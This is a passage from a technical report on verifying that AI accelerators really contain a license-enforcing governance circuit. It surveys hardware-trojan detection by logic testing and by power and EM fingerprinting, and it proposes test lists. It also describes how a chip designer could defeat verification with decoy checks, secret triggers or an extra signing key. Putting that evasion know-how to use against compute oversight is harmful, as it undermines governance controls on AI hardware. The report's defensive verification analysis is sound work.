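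Hasan and colleagues expect lower coverage where the target has features that the open design lacks. An AI accelerator would have many such features unless someone published a design close to it. The experiment was also easier than testing a real closed chip, because the researchers simulated both targets from source code and could see which events each program caused. With a finished chip, they would see only its outputs.

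### Why the coverage figures can mislead

Coverage is the share of sampled trojans that a set of test inputs activates, so it depends on how the researchers drew the sample. With only eight test inputs, DETERRENT activated every trigger in its sample for one benchmark circuit. *TrojanForge* (2024) chose the candidate signals in that circuit differently, and the same eight inputs missed some triggers. The paper warns that such coverage figures can create a false sense of security.

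An attacker can also avoid rare signals altogether. Test generators rely on typical trojans using rare signals, as *TroLL* (2023) explains, but the 64-wire trigger on the adder used signals that behaved like fair coins. None of those signals would appear on MERO's list, but random inputs would practically never fire the trigger. Lyu and Mishra did fire a trojan in which five of the 14 trigger signals were not rare. Their inputs had to set those five by luck, which is easy with five signals but practically impossible with 64.

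The trojans may be unrealistic. According to Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, nobody had yet reported a real hardware trojan attack, so researchers rely on invented examples, mostly from a public collection called TrustHUB. Krieg examined 83 of its designs and accepted only three as actual hardware trojans. Some of the objections matter little for tests of finished chips. Krieg rejected one design partly because its source code contains extra files that an engineer would notice. Other objections are more serious. Many of the malicious parts are in code that design tools cannot turn into gates, and a trojan that never reaches the silicon can't be used to measure how well a chip test works.

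*The Seeker's Dilemma* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024) adds that existing benchmarks reveal each trojan's location and size, so researchers can tune their detectors to find it. The paper's benchmark mixes infected and clean circuits without revealing which are which.

Scale is a further problem. The processor in the DETERRENT experiments has 23,511 gates, whereas *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) describes the task for complete systems as a search through millions of nodes. The license circuit's signature check needs only about 9,000 gates, so these methods could realistically search that circuit thoroughly for triggers. However, a bypass could be anywhere on the chip.

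### A test list for the license circuit

The license circuit would be as hard for a test generator to activate as a trojan with a very rare trigger. The wire that signals an accepted license is 1 only after a valid signature arrives. Random inputs would almost never contain a valid signature, and a solver that worked only through the chip's ordinary inputs would have to forge one. The verifier can skip this search because the authorizer can supply valid licenses on request.

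Suppose the arithmetic units perform 10^15 operations a second at full speed and a hundredth of that without a license. The verifier prepares a calculation of 10^15 operations, which should take 1 second at full speed and 100 seconds otherwise. The authorizer issues test licenses whose allowance covers exactly one run. The verifier then performs these tests in order, each with its own run of the calculation:

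| Test | What the verifier sends | Correct answer | Correct time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No license | Nothing, after switching the chip on | No license | 100 s |
| Valid | A license for the chip's current random number | Accepted | 1 s |
| Expired | Nothing, now that the allowance is used up | Expired | 100 s |
| Replayed | The same license again | Rejected | 100 s |
| Forged | A license signed with the wrong key, or a valid one with one bit changed | Rejected | 100 s |
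| Renewed | A license for the chip's new random number | Accepted | 1 s |

A clean result means more here than in a trojan search, where finding no errors could also happen because the inputs were badly chosen. Here the verifier can predict how long each test should take. A chip without the license circuit would take 1 second every time, and a chip that was simply slow would fail the second and sixth tests. If the times come out as predicted, something is checking licenses and something is changing the speed to match.

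The list does not show where the check takes place. Firmware, or a second chip in the same package, could give the same answers at the same speeds. If the specification requires a dedicated circuit on the die, the verifier needs other evidence that it is there.

The verifier also has less access to the chip than most trojan researchers assume. The MERO, TARMAC and DETERRENT experiments all assume "full scan," a test mode in which the tester can load any value into any memory cell. If this mode still works after a licensed chip leaves the factory, anyone with access to it could bypass the licensing by writing a large allowance straight into the counter. A later inspection should therefore confirm that scan access is closed, which leaves only the chip's ordinary inputs for testing.

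### Why the verifier must measure speed

A decoy with a complete, working signature check would get every entry in the answer column right. Only the last column would reveal it, because the decoy would take 1 second every time.

The timing has to be hard to fake. The verifier should use an independent clock and fresh random data, so that nobody can prepare the results in advance. It should also recompute a random sample of the results to confirm that the chip did the work.

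Even so, a slow run without a license shows only that the units ran slowly on that occasion, whereas a single fast run proves that the feature has failed. The owner's software might read the decoy's status reports and hold back work whenever there was no license, which would reproduce the whole time column. The verifier should therefore install trusted software for the test or measure activity in the arithmetic units directly.

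The verifier should also repeat the tests for each type of arithmetic unit and each number format, because an owner could move work to units that the enable line does not reach. With ten combinations, the six tests would take about 67 minutes per chip, nearly all of it in the slow runs. A calculation one hundredth as long would cut that to 40 seconds, if the verifier could still time the fast runs accurately.

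### Why no test list rules out a secret trigger

If a chip rejects all 10,000 random forgeries that the verifier sends, the verifier can be 95% confident that the chip accepts fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such forgeries. But a chip with the altered signature check described earlier, which also accepts any license containing one secret 64-bit value, would almost certainly pass this test.

If the same trigger were in every chip, the verifier could divide the search among 10,000 of them. With each chip testing a billion licenses a second, which is implausibly fast, the search would take about three weeks instead of 585 years. The attacker could respond with a 128-bit secret, which would need about 64 more gates and make the search 2^64 times longer. The secret could also be in the data for a calculation or in a sequence of ordinary commands, rather than in a license.

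A verifier who has the chip's true netlist is in a better position, because the solver can analyze the trigger circuit directly. Lyu and Mishra triggered eight of nine TrustHUB trojans with inputs generated from the clean netlists, and all nine with inputs generated from the infected netlists. But cryptography can defeat the solver too. An attacker might store a second public key next to the authorizer's and have the circuit accept signatures from either. To fire that trigger, the verifier would need a license signed with the attacker's private key, which the netlist does not contain. Someone reading the netlist carefully might notice the extra key, but no practical set of test inputs would reveal it.

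The gates of a trigger that never fires still draw power. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest also using MERO's inputs during power measurements, because these inputs make a trigger's gates switch more often, which makes the trigger easier to detect. They consider side-channel methods more effective than logic testing for trojans that take up more than 0.1% of a circuit's area. In a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors, 0.1% would be 80 million transistors, 2,000 times as many as in the entire license circuit.

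## Power fingerprinting: the 2007 experiment and its successors

A gate draws a burst of current when its output flips and leaks a little current the rest of the time, so even a dormant trojan adds slightly to a chip's power draw. This addition is hard to find in the power draw of a whole chip. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) was the first well-known attempt to do so. Its technique came from attackers who work out a chip's secret keys from its power draw.

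### Looking where genuine chips agree

The inspector runs the same inputs on every chip and records a power trace, which is a long series of readings taken in quick succession. The reading at time t is a sum of four terms:

P(t) = s(t) + v(t) + m(t) + τ(t)

Here s(t) is the average signal of genuine chips, v(t) is this chip's deviation from that average due to process variation, and m(t) is measurement noise. τ(t) is the trojan's contribution, which is zero in a genuine chip. Averaging many traces of one chip shrinks m(t) but not v(t), which is usually much larger than τ(t).

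Process variation follows patterns. A chip that draws more power than average at one moment usually does so at other moments too. In a hypothetical example, genuine chips vary with a standard deviation of 2 units at each of two moments, but the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A trojan that adds 1 unit at the second moment shifts that reading by half a standard deviation, which is too little to notice, but shifts the difference by ten standard deviations.

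A real trace has thousands of readings, and the most useful combinations are less obvious than a simple difference. To find them, Agrawal and colleagues used the Karhunen–Loève expansion, a close relative of principal component analysis. It treats each trace as a point in a space with one dimension per reading, where the genuine chips form a cloud that is long in some directions and thin in others. The inspection works roughly like this:

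1. Record many traces from each of a few chips and average them chip by chip.
2. Subtract the overall mean. What remains is mostly process variation.
3. Calculate how each pair of readings varies together, and from this find the cloud's axes and the spread of genuine chips along each one.
4. Keep the axes along which genuine chips vary little, and record the range of values they take there. These ranges are the fingerprint.
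5. Take the sample chips apart to confirm that they really were genuine.
6. Measure every other chip and reject any that falls outside the ranges.

The expansion cannot expose a trojan whose contribution lies along one of the long axes, where it looks like ordinary process variation. The sample also has to be large enough, because ten chips can reveal at most nine directions of variation. In a trace of 1,000 readings, the other 991 directions would seem to have none. The inspector should therefore set the limits with genuine chips that were not used to choose the axes.

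### What the 2007 experiment found

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on simulated circuits for RSA, a common form of public-key cryptography. Jin and Makris report in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008) that the trojans ranged from 1.4% down to 0.01% of the main circuit's size, and that the simulations covered three levels of process variation. The expansion detected trojans that a simple comparison of power traces missed, but only when the trojan was fairly large and the variation fairly low. Jin and Makris judged that small trojans could escape it in modern chips, where they put the variation at up to ±7.5%.

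Agrawal and colleagues said they could detect trojans between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth the size of the main circuit. They added that finding smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require designing the chips differently. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a ten-thousandth of that is 8 million, or 200 times the size of the whole license circuit. A hidden trigger that watches 64 wires needs only about 400 transistors, so it would be about 20,000 times too small to detect at that ratio.

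*An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification* (Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine, 2017) points out that the simulations left out measurement noise, so even that limit may be optimistic. *A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis* (2023) describes a similar method based on principal components and reports that detection starts to suffer when the trojan is as small as about 0.5% of the circuit, 50 times the size of the smallest trojan in the 2007 experiment.

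Later researchers mostly tried to reduce the background that hides a trojan. Jin and Makris did this by measuring delays instead of power. A trojan that adds an XOR gate to a wire slows every signal that uses the wire, and a larger chip does not make that delay any smaller. They simulated 990 genuine copies of a small encryption circuit and measured 10,432 delays in each. They then detected every copy in which a trojan taking up 0.13% of the area sat in the path of a signal. The method worked less well on trojans that only monitor a wire and barely slow it.

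Jin and Makris simulated each chip with its own altered cell library, so all copies of a given gate on a chip had the same basic speed. This made detection easier than it would be with the speed differences found between copies on a real chip.

### Comparing the regions of one chip

Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing* (2010), used one part of a chip as the reference for another. Two of them had worked on MERO, and they used it to choose inputs likely to stir up a trojan's trigger. Their method divides the chip into regions and looks for inputs that keep one region busy while the others stay as quiet as possible. The inspector measures the current I for each region in turn and calculates the relative difference between every two regions, i and j:

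S = (I_i − I_j) / I_i

Suppose the adder of a genuine chip draws 50 units and the subtractor 40, so S is 0.20. A second chip draws 10% less everywhere because of process variation, but its subtractor also contains a trojan that draws 1 unit. Its adder then draws 45 units and its subtractor 37, which lowers S to 0.18. The subtractor's reading alone would look harmless, since it is lower than on the genuine chip.

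The cancellation follows from how transistors work. The current of a switching gate is roughly k(V − T)^2, where V is the supply voltage, T is the threshold voltage at which the transistors turn on, and k depends on the type of gate. Process variation changes T in three ways. A shift that affects the whole chip multiplies the current of every region by about the same factor, which drops out of S. Random differences between gates mostly average out when enough gates switch together, and in the simulations 50 were enough. If nothing else varied, S would depend only on the numbers of switching gates in the two regions, n_i and n_j:

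S = (n_i − n_j) / n_i

Gradual variation across the die remains, and it can make one region faster than another. Neighboring regions are therefore better references than distant ones.

Du and colleagues simulated 500 genuine and 500 infected copies of a 32-bit arithmetic unit. The trojan took up less than 0.01% of the area, and threshold voltages varied by up to 20%. The test missed 5.9% of the infected copies and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the genuine ones. For a digital filter, the miss rate was 6.6% and the false alarm rate was 2.3%.

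They also measured ten real field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic can be changed by loading a new configuration. All ten ran the same small processor, and two also contained a trojan that took up 0.08% of the area. The method identified both and correctly placed the trojan in the subtractor. This result is encouraging, but it gives almost no information about false alarms, because the detection limits came from measurements of the eight trojan-free chips.

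Self-referencing still needs golden chips or a trustworthy simulation to find the correct value of S for each pair of regions, though some later methods avoid this. Du and colleagues argue that it can handle larger chips if the inspector uses more regions. For the 400-transistor trigger to make up even 0.01% of the active circuitry, the inspector would have to divide an H100 into about 20,000 regions and find inputs that activate each one separately. All the other regions would still leak current during each measurement.

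### Measurements on real chips

Sensors inside a chip can be closer to a trojan than a meter on the chip's power supply. Zhang and Tehranipoor's *RON* (2011) proposed spreading ring oscillators across the die. A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, so its signal keeps flipping between 0 and 1. The flipping slows when the local supply voltage drops, which can happen when a nearby trojan draws current. The network of oscillators added 10.8% to the area of a tiny benchmark circuit but only 0.9% to a larger one.

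Lecomte and colleagues used 60 such oscillators to measure how much a trojan changes a real chip. They used 24 FPGA boards and characterized the effect in detail on some of them. As a stand-in for a trojan, they placed a shift register of up to 64 bits around one of the oscillators. Each oscillator took about 6,667 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per cycle, and they measured this to within a quarter of a picosecond by averaging many cycles.

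Even while idle, the added register lengthened the cycle of the nearest oscillator by 150 picoseconds. Switching it on added only another 9. A trojan's presence was much easier to detect than its activity, at least for an oscillator right next to it. Elsewhere on the chip, the idle register added only about 20 picoseconds. But process variation caused differences of more than 500 picoseconds between two boards, and more than 200 between oscillators on the same board.

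They therefore tested whole production lots instead of single chips, because they assumed an attacker would alter the masks and so infect every chip. Suppose the readings of one oscillator vary between chips with a standard deviation of 100 picoseconds, after correcting for each chip's overall speed. A shift of 150 picoseconds would not stand out in one chip. But if the averages of 24 suspect chips and 24 genuine ones differed by that much, the gap would be about five times the standard deviation expected for the difference between those averages.

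Results from FPGAs may not carry over to ordinary chips. According to Lecomte and colleagues, an earlier attempt to repeat ring-oscillator results on a custom-made chip only partly succeeded, possibly because the chip's built-in counter was too coarse. Sensor readings are also weak evidence if the verifier distrusts the chip designer who built the sensors.

External probes avoid that problem. According to Lecomte and colleagues, Balasch and colleagues detected very small trojans from electromagnetic emissions, but only by carefully controlling the temperature.

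Another external method, backscattering, is meant for dormant circuits, which emit very little. The inspector directs a radio signal at the running chip and records the reflection. A gate connects its output to the power supply when the output is 1 and to ground when it is 0, so each flip slightly changes how the chip reflects radio waves. These changes add new frequencies to the reflection, at multiples of the chip's clock rate above and below the original signal. A dormant trojan can alter them because some of its gates are attached to wires that are in use. The inspector chooses the signal's strength and frequency, so the method does not depend on the trojan drawing much current. It can also reveal counterfeits that work like the original but have a different layout. But it still needs a reference for comparison, and the large heat sink on a running AI accelerator would probably obstruct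 the signal.

### Machine learning on power traces

Much recent work uses neural networks to find useful patterns in power traces. In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026) convert each trace into its component frequencies and feed these to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They reason that a dormant trojan may contain a counter that keeps running with the chip's clock, which adds power at particular frequencies. They used public recordings of an encryption circuit on an FPGA, with eight trojans that leak its key.

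The network classified 89.6% of traces correctly when the trojans were dormant and 92.3% when they were active, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its accuracy with dormant trojans ranged from 77.3% for one that only changes leakage current to 100% for one whose sequence generator never stops.

These figures are hard to apply to an inspection. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate network for each trojan and tested it on other traces of the same trojan, on the same FPGA. Each network had therefore been trained on thousands of examples of the trojan it had to find, and process variation could not cause errors. To imitate process variation, they also distorted the test traces, and accuracy with dormant trojans fell to 80.4% at the highest level of distortion. This check is useful, but a distortion with a simple formula may be easier to handle than the differences in a second chip.

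Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei came closer to the inspector's situation in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026), with a network that learns from clean traces only. It predicts each power reading from the previous 50, and a chip looks suspicious if the predictions are often wrong. They still needed some labeled examples of infected chips to set the threshold for suspicion. To measure sensitivity, they added random noise to clean traces in place of a dormant trojan. Accuracy was 55.7% when the noise was 1% of peak power, 80.2% at 3% and 92.2% at 5%.

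On an accelerator that draws 500 watts, 3% is 15 watts, while a circuit as small as the license circuit might draw a few thousandths of a watt. The trojans in the public recordings are also relatively large. The paper gives their sizes as 0.29% to 4.46% of the base circuit, so even the smallest share is nearly 6,000 times the license circuit's share of an H100. Senevirathne and colleagues describe the recordings as coming from two boards, whereas *PATCH-FFT* reports one board per trojan. Either way, there are too few boards to learn how thousands of genuine chips differ.

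### Switching the license circuit on and off

Researchers can measure a trojan's effect on an FPGA board by comparing measurements taken with the clean design loaded and then with the infected one. Nobody can remove a trojan from a finished accelerator this way. But a verifier can make a similar comparison for the license circuit, measuring the chip before and during a license check, because the circuit's signature check is idle until a license arrives.

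The logic tests left open whether anything on the accelerator die was actually checking the licenses. To find out, the verifier can look for the power that the signature check itself draws, measured at the die's own supply. The comparison needs two states that differ in as little else as possible:

- **On:** the verifier sends a steady stream of licenses, each with one bit of the signature changed. The circuit has to check each one and reject it, so the enable line stays at 0 and the arithmetic units stay slow.
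- **Off:** the verifier sends messages of the same length that, according to the specification, the chip discards before they reach the signature check.

Subtracting one average from the other cancels the chip's process variation and leaves the power of the signature check, Δ, plus whatever noise the averaging has not removed. If single traces have a noise of σ and the verifier records N of them in each state, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ × √(2/N). For Δ to be five times as large as this, the verifier needs

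N = 2(5σ/Δ)^2

Suppose the signature check draws 5 milliwatts while running, and the average power of a trace has a noise of 1 watt. Then 5σ/Δ is 5/0.005, or 1,000, and N is 2 million. If each trace lasts a millisecond, recording 4 million traces, 2 million for each state, takes 67 minutes.

| Power of the signature check | Noise per trace | Traces in each state | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mW | 1 W | 20,000 | 40 seconds |
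| 5 mW | 1 W | 2 million | 67 minutes |
| 0.5 mW | 1 W | 200 million | 4.6 days |
| 5 mW | 10 W | 200 million | 4.6 days |

Because of the square in the formula, a circuit one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as long to detect. Cutting the noise to a tenth makes detection a hundred times faster, which is a good reason to keep the arithmetic units idle during the test and measure as close to the die as possible.

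The verifier needs a difference of five standard deviations so that it rarely passes a chip without the circuit or fails a genuine one. With 2 million traces in each state, the standard deviation of the result is 1 milliwatt. A chip without the circuit would give results around 0 milliwatts, and a genuine chip around 5 milliwatts. If the verifier accepts anything above 3 milliwatts, a chip without the circuit passes about 0.1% of the time, and a genuine chip fails about 2% of the time. This meets the earlier target of passing no more than 1% of defeated chips, but only for chips where the circuit is missing or never runs.

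The formula assumes that the noise in each trace is independent of the noise in the others. Slow changes break this assumption. If the chip leaks 50 watts and leakage rises by 1% per degree, warming by a hundredth of a degree adds 5 milliwatts, as much as the signature check. If a verifier recorded all the "on" traces first and all the "off" traces an hour later, the difference between them might come from a change in room temperature. The verifier can avoid this by switching between the two states every few milliseconds, in random order, so that drift affects both equally. Anything that changes in step with the states would still spoil the result, including the chip's power management, if it adjusts the voltage or clock speed in response to the messages.

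### Why averaging cannot make two chips alike

Suppose the verifier instead compared a suspect chip with a golden chip whose design differed only by the license circuit. Averaging two million traces from each chip would reduce the noise in each average to 0.7 milliwatts. But if process variation makes chips of this design vary by 10 watts, the two chips will probably still differ by several watts. More traces would measure that difference more accurately, but they wouldn't show whether process variation or a missing circuit had caused it.

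Averaging over many chips reduces process variation, as in the tests of whole production lots, but here it would take an impractical number of chips. With 10 watts of variation in place of the noise, the same formula gives 200 million suspect chips and 200 million golden ones. The lot method worked for the FPGA sensors because the trojan's effect on the nearest sensor was about as large as the variation between chips, whereas here the effect is 2,000 times smaller than that variation.

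The methods of Agrawal and Du reduce this variation considerably, but they rely on regularities within the chip itself. Self-referencing seems well suited to checking the processing cores of an AI accelerator, which are many copies of the same design. If one core draws more power than its neighbors running the same program, someone may have added something to it. The license circuit, however, has no copy on the die. The verifier could compare it with a core, but would need a golden chip or a trusted simulation to know the correct ratio, and the variation in a core that draws several watts would hide 5 milliwatts.

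Petrie's design would spread thousands of identical security blocks across the chip, and comparing them could expose an attack on a few of them. But a designer who wanted the feature to fail would alter the layout that all the blocks share, and the altered blocks would still match one another. Comparison would also miss a bypass built into every core.

The on-off comparison similarly misses any trojan that does not react to the licenses, because it removes everything that is the same in both states. A bypass that constantly leaks a microwatt adds a microwatt to both averages, so the subtraction cancels it along with the process variation. The verifier cannot switch the bypass on and off, because only the attacker knows how to trigger it.

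### Activity without control

If a chip passes the on-off test, something on the die draws about 5 milliwatts whenever a license arrives. That could be the signature check, but it could also be a program on the chip's existing security processor, or useless gates that a dishonest designer added to draw the right amount of power.

Examining how power changes within each trace can make such substitutes less plausible. A signature check runs a fixed series of calculations, and the verifier can simulate the specified circuit to predict its power use in each clock cycle. A program on a general-purpose processor would produce a different pattern, and useless gates would have to reproduce the expected pattern for every license the verifier chose to send. Recovering the cycle-by-cycle pattern takes more traces than measuring average power, because a single reading is noisier than the mean of a whole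 trace.

But a dishonest designer could use a complete signature check as a decoy. It would draw the right power at the right times because it would do the same calculations as a connected one. Evidence that the check is connected still has to come from the speed of the arithmetic units.

The power draw also doesn't show that the signature check gives the right answers. Changing one bit of the stored public key would make the circuit reject every valid license, but its average power would hardly change. The logic tests would catch this error at once, but they would not catch a check that also accepts one secret 64-bit value, and the on-off test probably wouldn't either. The extra comparison takes a few hundred transistors in a circuit of about 40,000, so it might add 1% to the 5 milliwatts. To detect 0.05 milliwatts with the same equipment, the verifier would need 20 billion traces in each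 state, or more than a year of measurements per chip. Even then, the verifier would need to know the correct power draw to within 1%, and process variation alone makes the same circuit differ by more than that from one chip to the next.

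## Fingerprinting without a trusted reference chip

Power fingerprinting usually relies on trusted reference chips, called golden chips, and a verifier who distrusts the designer of an AI accelerator has no obvious source for them. Several research groups have tried to replace the golden chip with something easier to obtain: a trusted copy of the design, the other chips in the batch, or regularities within one chip's signal.

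Every chip of a given model may lack the license circuit, because the designer never included it or because someone removed it from the masks. We call this uniform omission. It means that no genuine chip exists, a problem that trojan researchers seldom face but that can arise when checking for governance features.

### Predicting genuine chips from a trusted design

*Hardware Trojan detection through golden chip-free statistical side-channel fingerprinting* (Liu, Huang and Makris, 2014) studies a small chip that encrypts data and transmits the result by radio. Two altered versions of the chip also leak the 128-bit encryption key, one key bit with each transmitted bit. The amplitude trojan is a single extra transistor in the power amplifier that makes the signal slightly stronger when the key bit is 0. The frequency trojan adds transistors to the circuits that generate the radio pulses, which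 slightly raises the frequency of the pulses when the key bit is 0. An attacker who knows about either trojan can read the key with an antenna and an oscilloscope.

These trojans are hard to see in any single measurement. Liu, Jin and Makris had the 40 chips made in an old 350-nanometer process for an earlier project, described in *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs* (2013). *Security and Trust in the Analog/Mixed-Signal/RF Domain* (Antonopoulos, Kapatsori and Makris, 2017) shows the transmission power of 40 clean transmitters, 40 with the amplitude trojan and 40 with the frequency trojan. Even with the trojans at the strongest of 15 settings, the power of all 80 infected transmitters stayed within three standard deviations of the clean average. But combining the power readings from six transmissions per chip and applying principal component analysis separated the three groups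 clearly.

The groups separated because the leak has to be regular enough for the attacker to decode, which also makes it regular enough to detect statistically. A dissertation on the same chips, *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*, adds that the signals in a radio circuit are closely correlated, so a modification is likely to disturb the correlations.

The 2013 test still learned what was normal from clean chips. In 2014 Liu, Huang and Makris replaced them with a simulation, which they corrected with measurements of process control monitors. These are simple test structures that foundries add to wafers to check how the manufacturing went. Some sit on the die itself and others in the kerf, the narrow strip between dies. The method works roughly like this:

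1. Simulate many copies of the trusted design, each with slightly different transistors. For each copy, record both the readings of the test structures and the side-channel fingerprint of the chip.
2. Learn from these copies how to predict the fingerprint from the readings.
3. Measure the real test structures and predict the fingerprints that genuine chips from that wafer should have.
4. Use a statistical model of the distribution's tails to add rare but genuine chips that the simulation was too small to include.
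5. Draw a boundary around the whole set and reject any chip outside it.

Suppose the simulation predicts that genuine chips transmit with an average power of 100 units, but the test structures show that this wafer's transistors are 5% weaker than the simulated ones. If weakening the transistors by 5% in the simulation reduces the power by 8 units, the boundary should be centered on 92. Without this correction, an inspector would suspect a genuine chip at 92 and pass an infected chip whose trojan had raised its power from 92 to 98.

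Liu and colleagues found the resulting boundary "almost equally effective" as one learned from golden chips. The result is stronger than most in this field because it comes from manufactured chips, but it covers only one small radio chip and two trojans that transmit constantly. A bypass around a license circuit has nothing to transmit, so it may not produce the regular pattern that exposed these trojans.

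The method also has trouble detecting small trojans, according to *LASCA* (2020), because a trojan must be fairly large to change a chip's power draw noticeably. *LASCA* measures delays instead. Its golden model uses standard software to estimate delays from the design and a trained model to adjust the estimates to fit real chips.

A verifier who inspects finished accelerators can't measure the test structures in the kerf, because the saw that separates the dies destroys them. The verifier would have to measure them at the factory before the wafer is cut, trust the factory's records, or rely on structures on the die. The simulation also needs a model of how the foundry's transistors behave and vary. That model normally comes from the foundry, so if the foundry is the suspect, the reference depends partly on information it supplied.

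*Hardware trojan detection through chip-free electromagnetic side-channel statistical analysis* (He et al., 2017) uses a simulated reference for electromagnetic emissions. It uses the design's source code to calculate the frequencies the chip should emit, then compares these with the measured frequencies. In *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) object that this approach still depends on accurate modeling and a trusted design. They add that the trojans in the experiment were already active, which an inspector cannot arrange for an unknown trojan.

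### Looking for irregularities in one chip's signal

An inspector without a trusted design can sometimes check for a property that every genuine chip should have. Antonopoulos and colleagues describe such a test for a mobile platform whose trojan transmits data at or below the level of background noise. The inspector makes the device repeat one task until its current settles into a steady cycle. A perfectly periodic signal contains only the frequency of the cycle and its multiples, so any other frequency that rises well above the noise is suspicious. Half of the 240 recordings came from the infected state. The clean recordings had at most 3 suspicious frequencies each, and the infected ones had more than 380.

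They also describe a monitor on the radio chip itself, meant to catch trojans that stay dormant during factory tests. It compares two transmissions with the same number of ones and zeros, which should have the same energy apart from noise. A trojan that leaks a key bit changes the energy of one of them.

Both tests work without a golden chip because the inspector knows in advance that a repeated task gives a periodic current and that equal messages need equal energy. A hardwired bypass would break neither rule. For example, an accelerator that always ran at full speed would draw a periodic current during a repeated task, as a licensed one would.

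In 2026 Tahghigh and Salmani published three papers on using electromagnetic emissions to detect trojans without a reference chip. All three use an encryption circuit, and the experiments ran on FPGAs. The method in the January paper is meant to detect a trojan that is always on. Software cuts each recording into short windows, finds the frequencies in each window, and identifies which ones stay stable over repeated runs. It then models the results as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, using a standard formula to choose the number of clusters based on the data. The software repeats these steps with windows of different lengths.

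Tahghigh and Salmani expected the number of clusters in a clean circuit to change with the window length, because short windows separate the steps of the encryption and long ones blur them together. They expected a trojan that runs continuously to look much the same at every length. They recorded 500 traces with and without a trojan that leaks the encryption key. The number of clusters fell as the windows grew longer in the clean circuit, but stayed low in the infected one, at about three for medium-length windows.

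In March, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) tested a similar key-leaking trojan and a 101-gate ring oscillator, this time allowing at most ten clusters. The key-leaking trojan's count stayed close to ten, whereas the similar trojan tested in January had produced about three clusters. The ring oscillator's count fell gradually as the windows grew, as the clean circuit's had in January.

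In both experiments, the key-leaking trojan made the number of clusters more stable. The March paper therefore relies less on the number itself than on how often it reaches the maximum and how much it varies between runs. But both measures are still compared with those from a clean version of the same circuit. An inspector with one unknown accelerator would not know how much variation to expect, and neither paper provides a fixed threshold or an error rate. Tahghigh and Salmani also acknowledge that the measurements are sensitive to the probe's position.

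### A trigger that fires too rarely

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, February 2026) covers trojans that need a trigger. Its method converts each electromagnetic trace into an image showing which frequencies are present at each moment. A neural network built for image recognition extracts features from the images, and further processing reduces each trace to a single number. If a trojan is active in some traces and dormant in others, the numbers should form two groups, and the method treats the larger group as normal.

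They tested one clean circuit and four infected ones on a single board, with 1,000 inputs each. The clean circuit's traces formed one group. The software assigned 50% and 40% of the traces to a second group for the two circuits whose trojans leak the key, and 21% and 35% for the two whose trojans disable the encryption. All four infected circuits counted as suspicious, which requires strong statistical evidence of two groups and at least 20% of the traces in the abnormal one. Because only one clean circuit was tested, the experiment gives little information about false alarms.

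The 20% requirement is a serious weakness. Tahghigh and Salmani write that a triggered trojan may appear in only 2–5% of traces, and their rule would clear such a chip. One of their trojans nearly escaped detection because it was active in only 106 of the 1,000 encryptions (10.6%). It passed the 20% mark only because the software wrongly added a similar number of normal encryptions to the abnormal group. A trojan triggered by a secret 64-bit value would almost certainly not activate in 1,000 inputs, so there would be no second group to find.

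An accelerator with a working license circuit should produce two groups of traces, one with a license and one without. If the verifier tested both conditions, this method could raise an alarm because the governance feature works. The verifier would have to reverse the rule and treat a single group as a sign of a problem, but the test would then be a less direct way to measure the chip's speed.

### Learning from devices presumed genuine

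A one-class detector learns only from examples of normal behavior and flags whatever looks different, so nobody has to guess what a trojan will look like. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) built one for microcontrollers, the small processors that run motors, sensors and similar equipment. They trained two neural networks against each other. One produced artificial power traces, and the other learned to tell these from real ones. After training, they used only the second network to score new traces.

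Thummala and colleagues tested an Atmel microcontroller running an encryption program, changing its firmware rather than its circuitry. They trained on 1,600 normal traces and used another 400 to set alarm thresholds at which either 1% or 5% of normal traces would cause a false alarm. They then tested four alterations, both individually and together.

| Alteration | Traces caught at 1% false alarms | Traces caught at 5% false alarms |
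|---|---|---|
| All four together | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Extra calculation, triggered by one value of the first input byte | 100% | 100% |
| Delay after the encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One flipped bit in each output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Backdoor command that the test never uses | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of traces from one microcontroller in one session, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of devices. Process variation therefore did not affect them. Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs testing on more devices and in more sessions.

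Two of the results are also hard to interpret. If the inputs were random, the trigger would have fired in only about 4 of 1,000 traces, since a byte has 256 possible values. The network flagged all 1,000, so in that case it must have reacted to something else, perhaps a small change in timing from the extra code. If the inputs all contained the trigger value, the test shows only that the network can detect an active trojan.

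The paper reports a score of 0.000 for detecting the backdoor, on a scale that measures how often an altered trace looks more suspicious than a normal one. It calls this chance-level performance, but chance would be 0.5. Taken literally, zero means that every backdoor trace looked more normal than every normal trace, which would happen only if the recordings differed in some consistent way. If equipment drift caused that difference, it could have inflated the other results too. The zero could also be a placeholder for a test that was bound to fail.

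The method could still help confirm a governance feature that exists only as firmware, because a chip usually draws power in a different pattern when it runs a different program. The method missed the backdoor because the backdoor never ran, so the verifier would have to make the chip run the feature during the measurement.

Thummala and colleagues say their approach works without "trusted reference hardware", but their procedure starts by collecting traces from "authenticated" devices. Someone has to establish that those devices are genuine, which makes them golden chips. If the verifier only assumes they are genuine, they are no more trustworthy than any other chips from the batch. A new firmware version, clock setting or supply voltage may also require new traces and new training.

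### When every chip lacks the feature

These methods react very differently to uniform omission:

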